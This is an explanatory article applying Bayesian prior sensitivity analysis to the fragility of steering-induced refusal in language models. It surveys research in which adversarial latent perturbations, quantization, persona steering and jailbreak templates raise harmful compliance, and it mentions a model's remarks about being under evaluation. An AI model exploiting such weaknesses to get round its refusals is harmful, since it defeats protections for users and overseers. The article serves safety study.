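# Prior Sensitivity Analysis for Judging How Fragile Steered Safety Behaviors Are

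## What does it mean to ask how fragile a steered safety behavior is?

In Bayesian statistics, prior sensitivity analysis measures how much a conclusion depends on the prior, which is what the analyst assumed before seeing the evidence. A conclusion is fragile if a small change in the prior would reverse it, and robust if only an extreme change would.

A steered safety behavior is a safe behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, that a developer produces or strengthens by adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to a language model's internal state while it runs. In a prior sensitivity analysis of this behavior, a researcher treats the steering vector as a change in the model's prior, calculates how far that prior could move before the safe conclusion flips, and converts that distance into the size of internal disturbance the behavior can withstand. This combines robust Bayesian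 statistics with experiments on disturbances inside language models. The two literatures have so far been separate, and no published study appears to have carried out the whole calculation on a language model.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector, called an activation, for each token. The activation starts as a stored vector for that token. Each layer then computes an update from it and the activations of earlier tokens, and adds the update to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this research, uses 4,096 numbers per activation. Changing those numbers partway through the layers can change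 the reply, even though the prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found a useful change by simple subtraction. It took the activations of a prompt expressing a property, such as love, at a chosen layer and subtracted those of a prompt expressing the opposite. Adding the difference to the activations of other prompts pushed the output toward the property. A vector from a single pair is noisy, because any two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the property. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) instead averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters added at the end, so most irrelevant differences cancelled.

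The standard recipe for refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the instruction ended, and took the difference of the two averages:

v = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

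Doing this at every layer and at several token positions gave them a pool of candidates. From the pool they kept the one vector that best induced refusal when they added it and best prevented refusal when they erased it, with little other change in the model's behavior. Steering then means replacing the activation h, at the chosen layer and at every token position, with

h′ = h + m·v

where m is the steering magnitude. Positive values of m push toward refusal, negative values push away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 0) on harmless ones. Then v would be (2, 1), and steering at m = 0.5 would add (1, 0.5) to every activation, whatever the prompt.

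The method adds the same vector whatever the prompt, which is both its appeal and its main drawback. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector to Gemma 7B, a Google model, and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried to avoid such over-refusal by computing the added vector from the activation, so that it is near zero on harmless prompts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an intervention meant to keep a model in its default assistant persona, which raises one component of the activation to a minimum value only when it falls below that value. Adding a fixed vector at one layer remains the simplest case and has the simplest arithmetic.

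Steering usually strengthens a tendency the model already has from training. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the refusing answer on 50 held-out questions. It was 0.56 at m = −1, 0.78 with no steering and 0.86 at m = +1. A developer cannot simply keep raising m, because the model's open-ended text got worse at larger magnitudes.

The phrase "the refusal direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. But steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the simplification is less misleading than it might seem.

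### Prior, likelihood and log-odds

Take two hypotheses about a model facing a particular request: it is acting as a cautious assistant that will refuse, or as a compliant one that will not. The prior is the probability of each before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true, and the posterior is the probability of each hypothesis afterwards. Odds, the ratio of one probability to the other, make the updating rule short:

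posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the cautious assistant, a probability of 0.8. The request contains wording that is three times as probable under the compliant hypothesis, so the posterior odds fall to 4 to 3, a probability of about 0.57. The cautious assistant is still slightly more probable. If the prior odds had been 3 to 1, the same wording would have made the two hypotheses equally probable.

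Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, that of 1/3 is −1.10, and their sum, 0.29, is the posterior log-odds. When the hypotheses are a safe and an unsafe concept, this sum is the safe log-odds, S: positive when the safe concept is ahead, zero at the tipping point. To get back to a probability one applies the sigmoid function,

σ(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

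which gives σ(0.29) = 0.57 and σ(0) = 0.5. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising S from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 0.95 to 0.98. For anyone judging fragility this matters a good deal. Safe log-odds of 4 and of 8 both correspond to probabilities above 0.98, and a modest test set would struggle to tell them apart, yet one has twice the margin of the other.

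In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) apply this arithmetic to language models, treating steering as a change of prior and the examples in a prompt as evidence. "Belief" here means the probability that best accounts for the model's outputs, and the term implies nothing about what, if anything, the model thinks.

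### Three meanings of "fragile"

One question is whether the model still refuses harmful requests under **noise**. To test this, researchers add random numbers to the activations across many requests and record the harmful-compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. Many papers call this the attack success rate. The result describes the model's typical behavior under untargeted disturbances.

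A **worst-case** test is stricter than a noise test. It sets a perturbation budget, the maximum length of the added vector, and the refusal passes only if no vector within that budget breaks it. The gap between the two tests can be very large. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any particular direction, whereas an adversary can point the whole vector in the direction that matters. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmful-compliance rate of 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under random perturbation at the most vulnerable layer, and 0.82 when the perturbation was chosen deliberately. That choice used a single gradient calculation, which may miss the most damaging vector, so the true worst case may be worse. For the same reason, a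 failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed.

One can also change the **input** and leave the model's internals alone. A user can forbid apologies and disclaimers, or fill the prompt with examples of the unwanted conduct. Bigelow and colleagues did the latter with up to 128 question-and-answer examples of personas such as "psychopathy". As examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly around a transition point, then levelled off. Steering shifted the transition point.

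These are different tests, and a behavior can pass one and fail another, but on the log-odds scale the perturbations subtract from the same margin. With the earlier prior odds of 4 to 1, S is 1.39 on a neutral request and 0.29 on the request with the suspicious wording. An internal disturbance that lowers S by 0.5 leaves the model refusing the first request but not the second. A statement that a steered refusal "survives" a perturbation of some size is therefore incomplete until it specifies the inputs and whether the perturbation was random or chosen to do harm.

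### Why activations move without an attacker

How large a disturbance a steered refusal can withstand matters mainly because activations shift in ordinary use. It matters less for sabotage, since someone with enough access to tamper with a model's activations could usually just delete the steering vector.

One cause is numerical approximation. Models on phones and laptops are usually compressed by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, which changes their activations. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) reports that such rounding increased harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as did random noise in its weights or activations. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that rounding made one small model more compliant in one setting and another model less compliant in a different setting. Random errors of the same size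 had an average effect close to zero, which suggests that a disturbance's direction matters as well as its size.

The other cause is steering for an unrelated purpose. A vector that a developer adds to change a model's personality is also a perturbation to refusal, and often a large one. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models toward traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness and measured refusal on 100 harmful requests. Some vectors raised harmful compliance and others lowered it. In their most extreme example, steering Qwen 14B toward self-awareness raised harmful compliance from 4 to 42 percent, and combining this steering with a simple jailbreak template (a wrapper meant to get past refusal) raised it to 80 percent.

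A steering vector's geometry predicted the harm better than its meaning did. In five of the six models, the angle between the vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in the vector's effect under one of the attacks, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none. According to a compatible explanation in *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering for harmless purposes moves the activations of harmful prompts toward the region that harmless prompts normally occupy, which shrinks the margin for refusal.

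Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured how steering three traits affected harmful compliance under a range of jailbreak attacks. Average harmful compliance rose from 24.5 to 35.0 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0 to 26.8 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5 to 12.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama's worst case, it rose from 4.7 to 51.2 percent. Removing one learned direction from each steering vector undid most or all of the average increase while keeping the intended effect. Much of the increase therefore came from a part of the vector that the intended effect did not need.

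Steering with a protective aim can do the same. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop it contradicting the text it had been given, and the model became partly willing to answer harmful requests. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a forum post, reports that before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered the model to suppress its remarks about being under evaluation, and this sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses.

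Nearly all of these measurements tested refusal that came from training, so they don't show whether refusal that depends on a steering vector is more or less fragile. Steered refusal might fail sooner, because the vector acts at one layer while training adjusts the whole network, or it might hold longer, because the developer can increase m.

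## How do statisticians measure how much a conclusion depends on the prior?

Few Bayesian statisticians would claim that a prior is exactly right, so robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of alternatives, called the prior class. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the class and finds the lowest and highest posterior values. A conclusion is robust with respect to that class if it holds over the whole range.

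Imprecise priors can still lead to fairly precise conclusions. Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, worked through a 17-variable probabilistic model for diagnosing car trouble. He let the prior probability that the battery was old range from 0.6 to 0.8, and also left the behavior of the lights imprecise. Given that the car would not start, the probability that the battery had good power stayed between 0.70 and 0.73.

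Whether a conclusion counts as robust, however, depends on the class of priors considered. Every conclusion is robust if the class contains only one prior, and almost every conclusion is fragile if it contains all possible priors. Most of the analyst's work is therefore choosing a class that matches the errors they are worried about, and measuring its size.

### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose that 99 percent of a factory's parts are sound, and that faulty parts fail an inspection 20 times as often as sound ones. The prior odds that a part is sound are 99 to 1. If the part fails the inspection, the posterior odds are 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, so it is still probably sound, with a probability of 0.83.

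This conclusion reverses when the posterior for A drops below 0.5, which happens if the prior odds fall below 20 to 1. Those odds correspond to a prior probability of 20/21, or about 0.952. The inspector then needs to know whether 0.99 is far from 0.952, and statisticians have several ways to measure that distance.

### Mixing in another prior

The ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form

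π(θ) = (1 − ε)·π₀(θ) + ε·q(θ)

where θ stands for a hypothesis, π₀ is the original prior, q is any other distribution, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. In the factory, this is the worry that a share ε of the parts comes from a second supplier about which the inspector knows nothing.

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give exact posterior bounds for this class, which they credit to a 1973 result by Peter Huber. With two hypotheses the bounds are easy to derive. Let p₀ be the original prior probability of A, and let λ be the factor by which the evidence favors B. A prior probability x for A leads to a posterior of

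x / (x + λ(1 − x))

The posterior is lowest if all the second supplier's parts are faulty, so that x = (1 − ε)p₀, and highest if they are all sound, so that x = (1 − ε)p₀ + ε. At ε = 0.01, the posterior for A can range from 0.71 to 0.83. The range is lopsided because a prior of 0.99 can fall much further than it can rise.

Setting the lowest posterior to 0.5 gives the contamination at which the conclusion flips:

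ε = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] / p₀ = 1 − 0.952/0.99 = 0.038

If 3.8 percent of the parts might come from a supplier that makes only faulty ones, the inspector can no longer conclude that the failed part is probably sound.

The analyst can restrict q to rule out the pessimistic assumption that a supplier has no sound parts at all. If at most half of the second supplier's parts could be faulty, flipping the conclusion takes ε = 0.077, about twice the value without the restriction. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) lists several papers from the 1980s, including one by Berger and Berliner, that used different choices of q.

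The conclusion is this sensitive partly because the prior and the evidence conflict. If the part had passed a test that favored A by 20 to 1, contamination would have to reach 0.95 to overturn the conclusion. Al-Labadi and Evans prove a more general version of this for inferences that rank hypotheses by how much the data raise their probability. These inferences are robust in practice when the prior and the data agree, but may not be when the data suggest that the truth lies in a region with low prior probability.

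### Limiting the change in the odds

The inspector may instead worry that the factory's own record of faults is wrong by some factor. The density-ratio class covers this case by including every prior whose odds between any two hypotheses differ from the original odds by at most a factor of k. *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRoberts and Hartigan, 1981) introduced the class in a more general form, with a lower and an upper limit on the weight of each hypothesis. An analyst may choose any weights between the limits and then rescale them to add up to one. Setting the lower limit to the original prior, π₀, and the upper limit to k·π₀ gives the single-factor version.

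Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, state the bounds for the general class. For two hypotheses and a single k, they reduce to

lowest posterior = p / (p + k(1 − p))

highest posterior = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where p is the posterior for A under the original prior. With p = 0.83 and k = 2, the range is 0.71 to 0.91. The conclusion flips when k equals the posterior odds, 4.95. On the logarithmic scale that is a shift of ln 4.95 = 1.60, exactly the posterior log-odds. With two hypotheses, then, a density-ratio class is simply an interval that extends ln k to either side of the original log-odds.

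Bayesian updating leaves k unchanged. Suppose that one analyst starts with prior odds O₁ and another with O₂, and that both see evidence favoring B by a factor λ. Their posterior odds are O₁/λ and O₂/λ. Dividing one by the other gives

(O₁/λ) / (O₂/λ) = O₁/O₂

so λ cancels, and the analysts' odds differ by the same factor after the evidence as before it. With more than two hypotheses, the same cancellation works for every pair. Smith and Rigat (2008), in *Isoseparation and Robustness in Finite Parameter Bayesian Inference*, call this the isoseparation property. It requires only that the data be possible under every hypothesis. It also works in both directions: by this measure, evidence never drives two analysts apart and never brings them together.

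With the ε-contamination class, by contrast, evidence can turn a small contamination of the prior into a large contamination of the posterior. Suppose that 3.8 percent of all parts come from the second supplier and that every one of them is faulty. Faulty parts fail the inspection far more often, so the second supplier accounts for about 40 percent of the parts that fail. According to Wang and colleagues, *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors* (Wasserman, 1992) proved that the density-ratio class is the only one that keeps its form both under updating and when the analyst averages out parameters that are not of interest.

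Conclusions can still converge when k stays constant. When the posterior probability is 0.998, doubling or halving the odds moves it only between 0.996 and 0.999. For a numerical quantity, such as an average weight, DeRobertis and Hartigan showed that with enough data the range of posterior estimates shrinks in proportion to the posterior standard deviation. The analysts still disagree by the same factor about the relative odds of any two values, but they all rule out most values.

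The bounds become less exact when the analyst predicts an event that the hypotheses make more or less likely but do not determine. Suppose that a sound part lasts a year with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.2. With k = 2, the probability that the part lasts a year lies between 0.70 and 0.84. Applying the factor of 2 directly to the odds of lasting a year gives a wider range, 0.64 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues note that this shortcut is conservative because its range always contains the true one.

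Continuous parameters cause a more serious problem. Two bell-shaped priors with slightly different centers look almost identical, but the ratio between them grows without limit in the tails, so no finite k covers both. Smith and Rigat avoid this by comparing priors only within a small region around the values that matter. The problem does not arise with a finite list of hypotheses that each have nonzero prior probability.

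### Why the two measures disagree

Now suppose a second factory makes only one faulty part in 10,000, so the prior for A is 0.9999. The inspection and its result are the same.

| | Prior for A = 0.99 | Prior for A = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for A | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| Contamination ε that flips the conclusion | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Factor k that flips the conclusion | 4.95 | 500 |
| The same factor as a log-odds shift | 1.60 | 6.21 |

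Measured by ε, the conclusion about the second factory is hardly any safer. Measured in log-odds, its margin is nearly four times as large.

The reason is that ε depends on differences in probability, while k depends on ratios. In both factories, the conclusion flips when the prior falls to 0.952. Reaching that point means moving 3.8 percentage points of probability from A to B in the first factory, where the prior starts at 0.99, and 4.8 in the second, where it starts at 0.9999. But the odds of a fault must rise about fivefold in the first factory and 500-fold in the second. Even with a prior arbitrarily close to certainty, the conclusion would flip at ε = 1/(1 + λ), which is 1/21 or 0.048. The second factory is already very close to that ceiling, and a better production record cannot raise the ceiling.

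Both measures are valid, but they address different risks. The factory's excellent record offers little protection against a batch from an unknown supplier, because the record does not apply to that batch. A mistake in the record would have to be enormous to matter. Bigelow and colleagues model steering as a disturbance that adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, so the density-ratio class is the natural match.

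### Mixing on the logarithmic scale

A third class, geometric contamination, also mixes the original prior with a rival, but multiplies where ε-contamination adds:

π(θ) ∝ π₀(θ)^(1 − ε) · q(θ)^ε

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. With two hypotheses, this amounts to taking a weighted average of log-odds:

new log-odds = (1 − ε)·(original log-odds) + ε·(rival log-odds)

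Al-Labadi and colleagues trace the use of this class in robustness studies to a 1991 paper by Gelfand and Dey.

Here the analyst has to restrict the rival, because a rival that gives A zero probability has log-odds of minus infinity, and any positive share of it makes the posterior probability of A zero. If the rival's odds can be no more extreme than 99 to 1 in either direction, its log-odds lie between −4.60 and +4.60, and the posterior log-odds for A range from 1.60 − 9.19ε to 1.60. At ε = 0.1, the posterior probability of A is between 0.66 and 0.83. With a rival under which 99 percent of parts are faulty, the conclusion flips at ε = 0.174. Ordinary contamination with the same rival flips it at ε = 0.038.

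The number ε therefore means little unless the analyst also specifies how the mixing works. Geometric contamination is much closer to the density-ratio class than to ordinary ε-contamination. Smith and Rigat show that, on the log scale, the mixture's distance from the original prior is exactly ε times the rival's distance, so a rival that is a factor of K away produces a mixture that is a factor of K^ε away.

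### Working back from the conclusion

All of these methods start with a class of priors and calculate what happens to the conclusion. Reverse-Bayes analysis runs the other way. The analyst fixes the posterior at the point where the conclusion would just fail, and solves for the prior:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

In the factory, posterior odds of 1 and a likelihood ratio of 1/20 for A give prior odds of 20 to 1. Anyone who thinks the prior odds of a sound part are higher than that should accept the conclusion.

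*Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the British statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it more than 70 years ago. Good's example was extrasensory perception, where believers and skeptics don't agree on a prior. If someone correctly guesses n random digits in a row, the likelihood ratio is 10ⁿ, because each correct guess is ten times as probable if the person has the power as it is by chance. After 20 correct guesses, the power is more probable than not for anyone whose prior odds were better than 1 in 10²⁰. After three, chance is still the more probable explanation for anyone whose prior odds were worse than 1 in 1,000. Believers and skeptics can therefore see which priors they would have to defend without first agreeing on one.

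Robert Matthews later extended the method to estimates of an effect's size. Take a study whose 95 percent confidence interval runs from L to U and excludes zero. The analyst imagines a skeptic whose prior is a bell curve centered on zero, and asks how narrow that curve must be for the posterior interval just to include zero. The answer is a curve with 95 percent of its probability between −SL and +SL, where

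SL = (U − L)² / (4√(UL))

Held and colleagues applied this to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The estimated effect on the log-odds of death was −0.53, with an interval from −0.82 to −0.25, which gives SL = 0.18. A skeptic can therefore still doubt the result if there is good outside evidence that such drugs rarely cut the odds of death by more than about 16 percent. When they pooled seven trials, SL fell to 0.13, so to doubt the pooled result a skeptic would need good evidence for a tighter limit of about 12 percent.

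Some statisticians object that working backward invites cheating, because a researcher could pick whatever prior gives the desired answer. That would be a fair complaint if the researcher then adopted the prior, but a sensitivity analysis uses the overturning prior only as a reference point. The analyst still has to judge whether anyone could reasonably hold it. Reverse-Bayes analysis finds the prior of 0.952, but whether that is close to 0.99 depends on whether the analyst measures the distance in ε or in log-odds.

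### Measuring the effect of a small change

With two hypotheses, an analyst can find the tipping point with a line of algebra. This may not be possible with complicated models. An approach that takes less computation is to calculate local sensitivity, the derivative that measures how quickly the posterior changes as the prior starts to change.

For contamination that puts everything on B, the derivative of the posterior for A at ε = 0 is

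−p(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)

which is −14 for the first factory and −20 for the second. The second factory's conclusion is thus more sensitive to a slight contamination, even though it takes slightly more contamination to overturn it. For a shift in the log-odds, the derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.14 for the first factory and 0.002 for the second.

Analysts can be badly misled if they use a derivative to estimate the distance to the tipping point. Extending the second factory's slope of 0.002 in a straight line implies that the log-odds would have to move by 250 before the posterior reached 0.5, but the true figure is 6.21. The sigmoid curve is so flat near 1 that a near-zero slope there is a poor guide to that distance. Working with the log-odds throughout avoids the problem, because a one-unit shift in the prior log-odds moves the posterior log-odds by exactly one unit.

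Another local measure tracks changes in the whole posterior instead of one probability. Al-Labadi and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and calculate the curvature of the divergence between the old and new posteriors at ε = 0. Under the original posterior, this curvature is proportional to the variance of q/π₀ for ordinary contamination and of ln(q/π₀) for geometric contamination.

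They tried both on 20 simulated tosses of a fair coin, 11 of which came up heads. In one comparison, the rival prior had the same average as the original but was more tightly concentrated around it. When the original prior treated all biases of the coin as equally likely, the curvature was 0.21 for ordinary contamination and 0.10 for geometric. When it expected heads only a quarter of the time, the figures were 0.33 and 3.01. Changing the original prior therefore raised the ordinary figure by about half and the geometric figure about 30-fold, so the choice of class matters as much for small changes as for large ones.

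Power-scaling raises the original prior to a power α and rescales it, so the analyst doesn't need a rival prior. Powers below 1 flatten the prior and powers above 1 sharpen it. With two hypotheses, scaling multiplies the prior log-odds by α. The first factory's prior log-odds are 4.60 and the tipping point is ln 20 = 3.00, so the conclusion flips at α = 0.65, compared with α = 0.33 for the second factory. To measure sensitivity to small changes in α, the analyst can take the derivative of the posterior probability p with respect to ln α at α = 1, which equals p(1 − p) times the prior log-odds. The result is 0.64 for the first factory and 0.02 for the second.

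The method is convenient because it requires only one number, but it can change the prior in only one direction. Lowering α can weaken a prior that favors A, but can never make it favor B. If the evidence had also favored A, no α between 0 and 1 would have overturned the conclusion. If the original prior had given A and B equal odds, power-scaling would not have changed it, no matter how uncertain the analyst was about it.

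### The brittleness theorems

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) presents the most radical challenge to this way of measuring robustness. Owhadi and his colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91, and small mistakes about the number of coins or their fairness barely change that probability.

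The problem arises when the data are decimal numbers and the analyst must put a prior on a continuous range of possible distributions. Owhadi and colleagues consider all models within a small total variation distance of the original, where total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. They prove that, however small the permitted distance, the posterior estimates from these nearby models cover the entire range possible under the original prior if the instruments record the data finely enough, and that collecting more data does not help.

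Matching the original model's general features doesn't help either. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) gives an example in which an analyst estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. The analyst specifies a prior for the average, the average square, the average cube and so on, for any finite number of such features. The lowest and highest posterior estimates consistent with these specifications still approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become finer.

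One of their examples shows how this happens. An analyst sees a single data point at 0.5 and wants to estimate the average of the distribution it came from. Under model a, the posterior estimate is 0.5. Model b is the same, except that nearly all of its distributions have a very narrow gap around 0.5, where the probability density is a billion times lower. The only distributions without the gap are those with averages close to 1. Because the gap is so narrow, the two models are almost identical in total variation distance. But the data point falls in the gap, where the distributions that have one make it almost impossible. Under model b, nearly all the posterior probability therefore goes to the few distributions without a gap, and the estimate jumps to almost 1.

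One objection is that nobody would hold such a prior, because it gives the observed data almost no probability by placing a gap exactly where the data turned out to be. A report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Brittleness and Bayesian Inference*, argues that priors that depend on the observed data are not valid, so the extreme posteriors are irrelevant to real Bayesian inference. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so this argument would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis. Their claim about the worst prior is too strong for the factory example. With only two hypotheses, the worst contamination for A always puts all its probability on B, and the inspector can identify it before seeing any evidence.

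Owhadi and colleagues give a stronger answer to the complaint about improbable data. They require every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, the highest estimate before seeing the data is 0.5. With α = 1 it stays at 0.5, but the analyst learns nothing because the data cannot favor any distribution over another. It rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and to 0.99 with α = 10. If the tolerance applies to each data point separately, the effect compounds, and a tolerance of 10 percent per point raises the highest estimate to 0.98 after 20 points. They conclude that there is a tradeoff between learning and robustness.

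These figures are less alarming when expressed as odds. The bound in the example is 1/(1 + 1/α²), which corresponds to odds of α² to 1, so a twofold tolerance in each direction moves the odds by at most a factor of four. Once the analyst limits how improbable the data can be, the shift is finite and easy to calculate, although it can still be large. Much of it comes from uncertainty about the likelihood rather than from the prior in the ordinary sense.

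In a later blog post, also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel discuss a related result about how posteriors behave as data accumulate. In the comments, Christian Hennig suggested that Bayesians could avoid the troublesome priors "because they look silly". Owhadi and Scovel replied that this works if the range of parameters is bounded and the model includes the true distribution. If the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior may not be robust.

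The choice of distance explains much of the disagreement. In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2020) proves that when only the prior changes, the total variation distance between the posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors. Here Z is the average likelihood of the data under the original prior, on a scale where the likelihood never exceeds 1. If every faulty part fails the inspection, Z is the share of the first factory's parts that fail, about 6 percent, and the multiplier is 34. An error of 0.001 in the prior can then change the posterior by at most 0.034. But as the data become more detailed, any particular observation becomes less probable, so Z approaches zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

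Density-ratio classes avoid this weakness because k stays the same whatever the data. They do so by excluding priors like the one behind model b, which gives probability to distributions with a gap. The original prior gave those distributions zero probability, so no finite k can cover the difference. Smith and Rigat explain earlier instability results in a similar way, arguing that the total variation distance between two priors has almost no bearing on the distance between their posteriors.

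The theorems do not apply when there are only two hypotheses, but a mild form of the same effect still appears. Suppose the prior odds for A are a billion to one and the evidence favors B by a million to one. The posterior odds for A are still a thousand to one, a probability of 0.999. Raising the prior probability of B from one in a billion to one in a million would overturn that conclusion. That change can be described as a contamination of about one part in a million or as a thousandfold error in the prior odds.

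## Why can steering be read as a change in the model's prior?

The tools of robust Bayesian analysis apply to steering only if adding a steering vector has the same effect as changing a prior. Bigelow and colleagues argue that it does, within limits. They released their paper in November 2025, revised it in March 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their argument combines an assumption about how models represent concepts with an assumption about how models learn from examples. Bigelow and colleagues tested the resulting formula, which has four adjustable numbers, on several models.

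### Personas as hypotheses

The account builds on earlier work that treats a language model's predictions as a form of inference. On this view, the prompt contains clues about which latent concept applies, and the output is a weighted average of what the model would produce under each concept:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, c is a latent concept, and the sum runs over all concepts. Bigelow and colleagues reduce these to two: a target persona c, and its complement c′, which covers all behavior that does not fit the persona. As before, the log-odds of the persona are the prior log-odds plus the evidence in the prompt:

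log o = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

They also assume that the model gives the persona's answer whenever the persona applies, and the opposite answer otherwise. The probability of the persona's answer is therefore σ(log o), so a researcher can infer the log-odds from the model's answers.

### Why steering adds a constant

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present, and the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. If this is right, a simple formula can read the log-odds of a concept from an activation h:

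log-odds = w·h + b₀

The product w·h means multiplying the matching entries of w and h and adding up the results. The vector w points along the concept's direction, and b₀ is a fixed number. Steering replaces h with h + m·v, which gives

w·(h + m·v) + b₀ = (w·h + b₀) + m·(w·v)

Steering changes the log-odds by a·m, where a = w·v. Since a does not depend on h, the change is the same for every prompt.

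In the earlier example, activations had two entries, averaging (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 0) on harmless ones, so v was (2, 1). If w is (0.4, 0.2) and b₀ is −1, the log-odds of refusal are 0.4 for the average harmful instruction and −0.6 for the average harmless one. Here a = 1, so steering at m = 0.5 adds 0.5 to both, raising them to 0.9 and −0.1. This multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.65 in each case.

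In Bayes' rule, the evidence term depends on the prompt and the prior does not. Steering at magnitude m shifts the odds by the same factor for every prompt, so it has the same effect as multiplying the prior odds by e^(a·m). That factor is also the distance between the original and steered priors on the scale that the density-ratio class uses.

We could equally call the shift a piece of evidence that accompanies every prompt, and the arithmetic would be the same. For a sensitivity analysis, it matters much more whether the shift is constant across prompts. The derivation partly assumes this by treating the concept's log-odds as a fixed linear function of the activation at one layer. In a real model, the layers above the steered one could respond to the same added vector differently on different prompts. A real steering vector is also only an estimate of the concept's direction, so Bigelow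 and colleagues estimate *a* from the model's behavior rather than calculating it from the vector's geometry.

### Why examples add evidence

For the evidence term, they consider a prompt containing N questions, each followed by the answer the persona would give. They borrow a rule from a 2008 model of how people learn concepts, in which a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each example that contradicts it. All N examples contradict c′ and none contradicts c, so the evidence for the persona should grow in proportion to N.

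Language models learn more slowly than this. Several studies had found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the number of examples, so that later examples help less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives

A·(1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ [A/(1 − α)]·N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples. This discount does not come from Bayes' rule, because an ideal observer who treated the examples as independent would have α = 0. The formula therefore describes a reasoner that combines evidence with its prior correctly but undercounts the evidence.

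### The full model and the crossover point

Putting the two parts together gives the belief dynamics model:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b stands for the log prior odds without steering. (Some equations in the paper have minus signs that seem to contradict this one. The paper's appendix uses a mirror image of the usual sigmoid function, and with the standard function the signs agree.)

The persona overtakes its complement when log o reaches zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which this happens:

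N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, there is no crossover, because the persona is ahead before the model has seen any examples.

The table below gives the probability of an unwanted persona when a = 4, b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. The parameter values are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from any model.

| Examples in the prompt | m = −0.5 | m = 0 | m = 0.5 |
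|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
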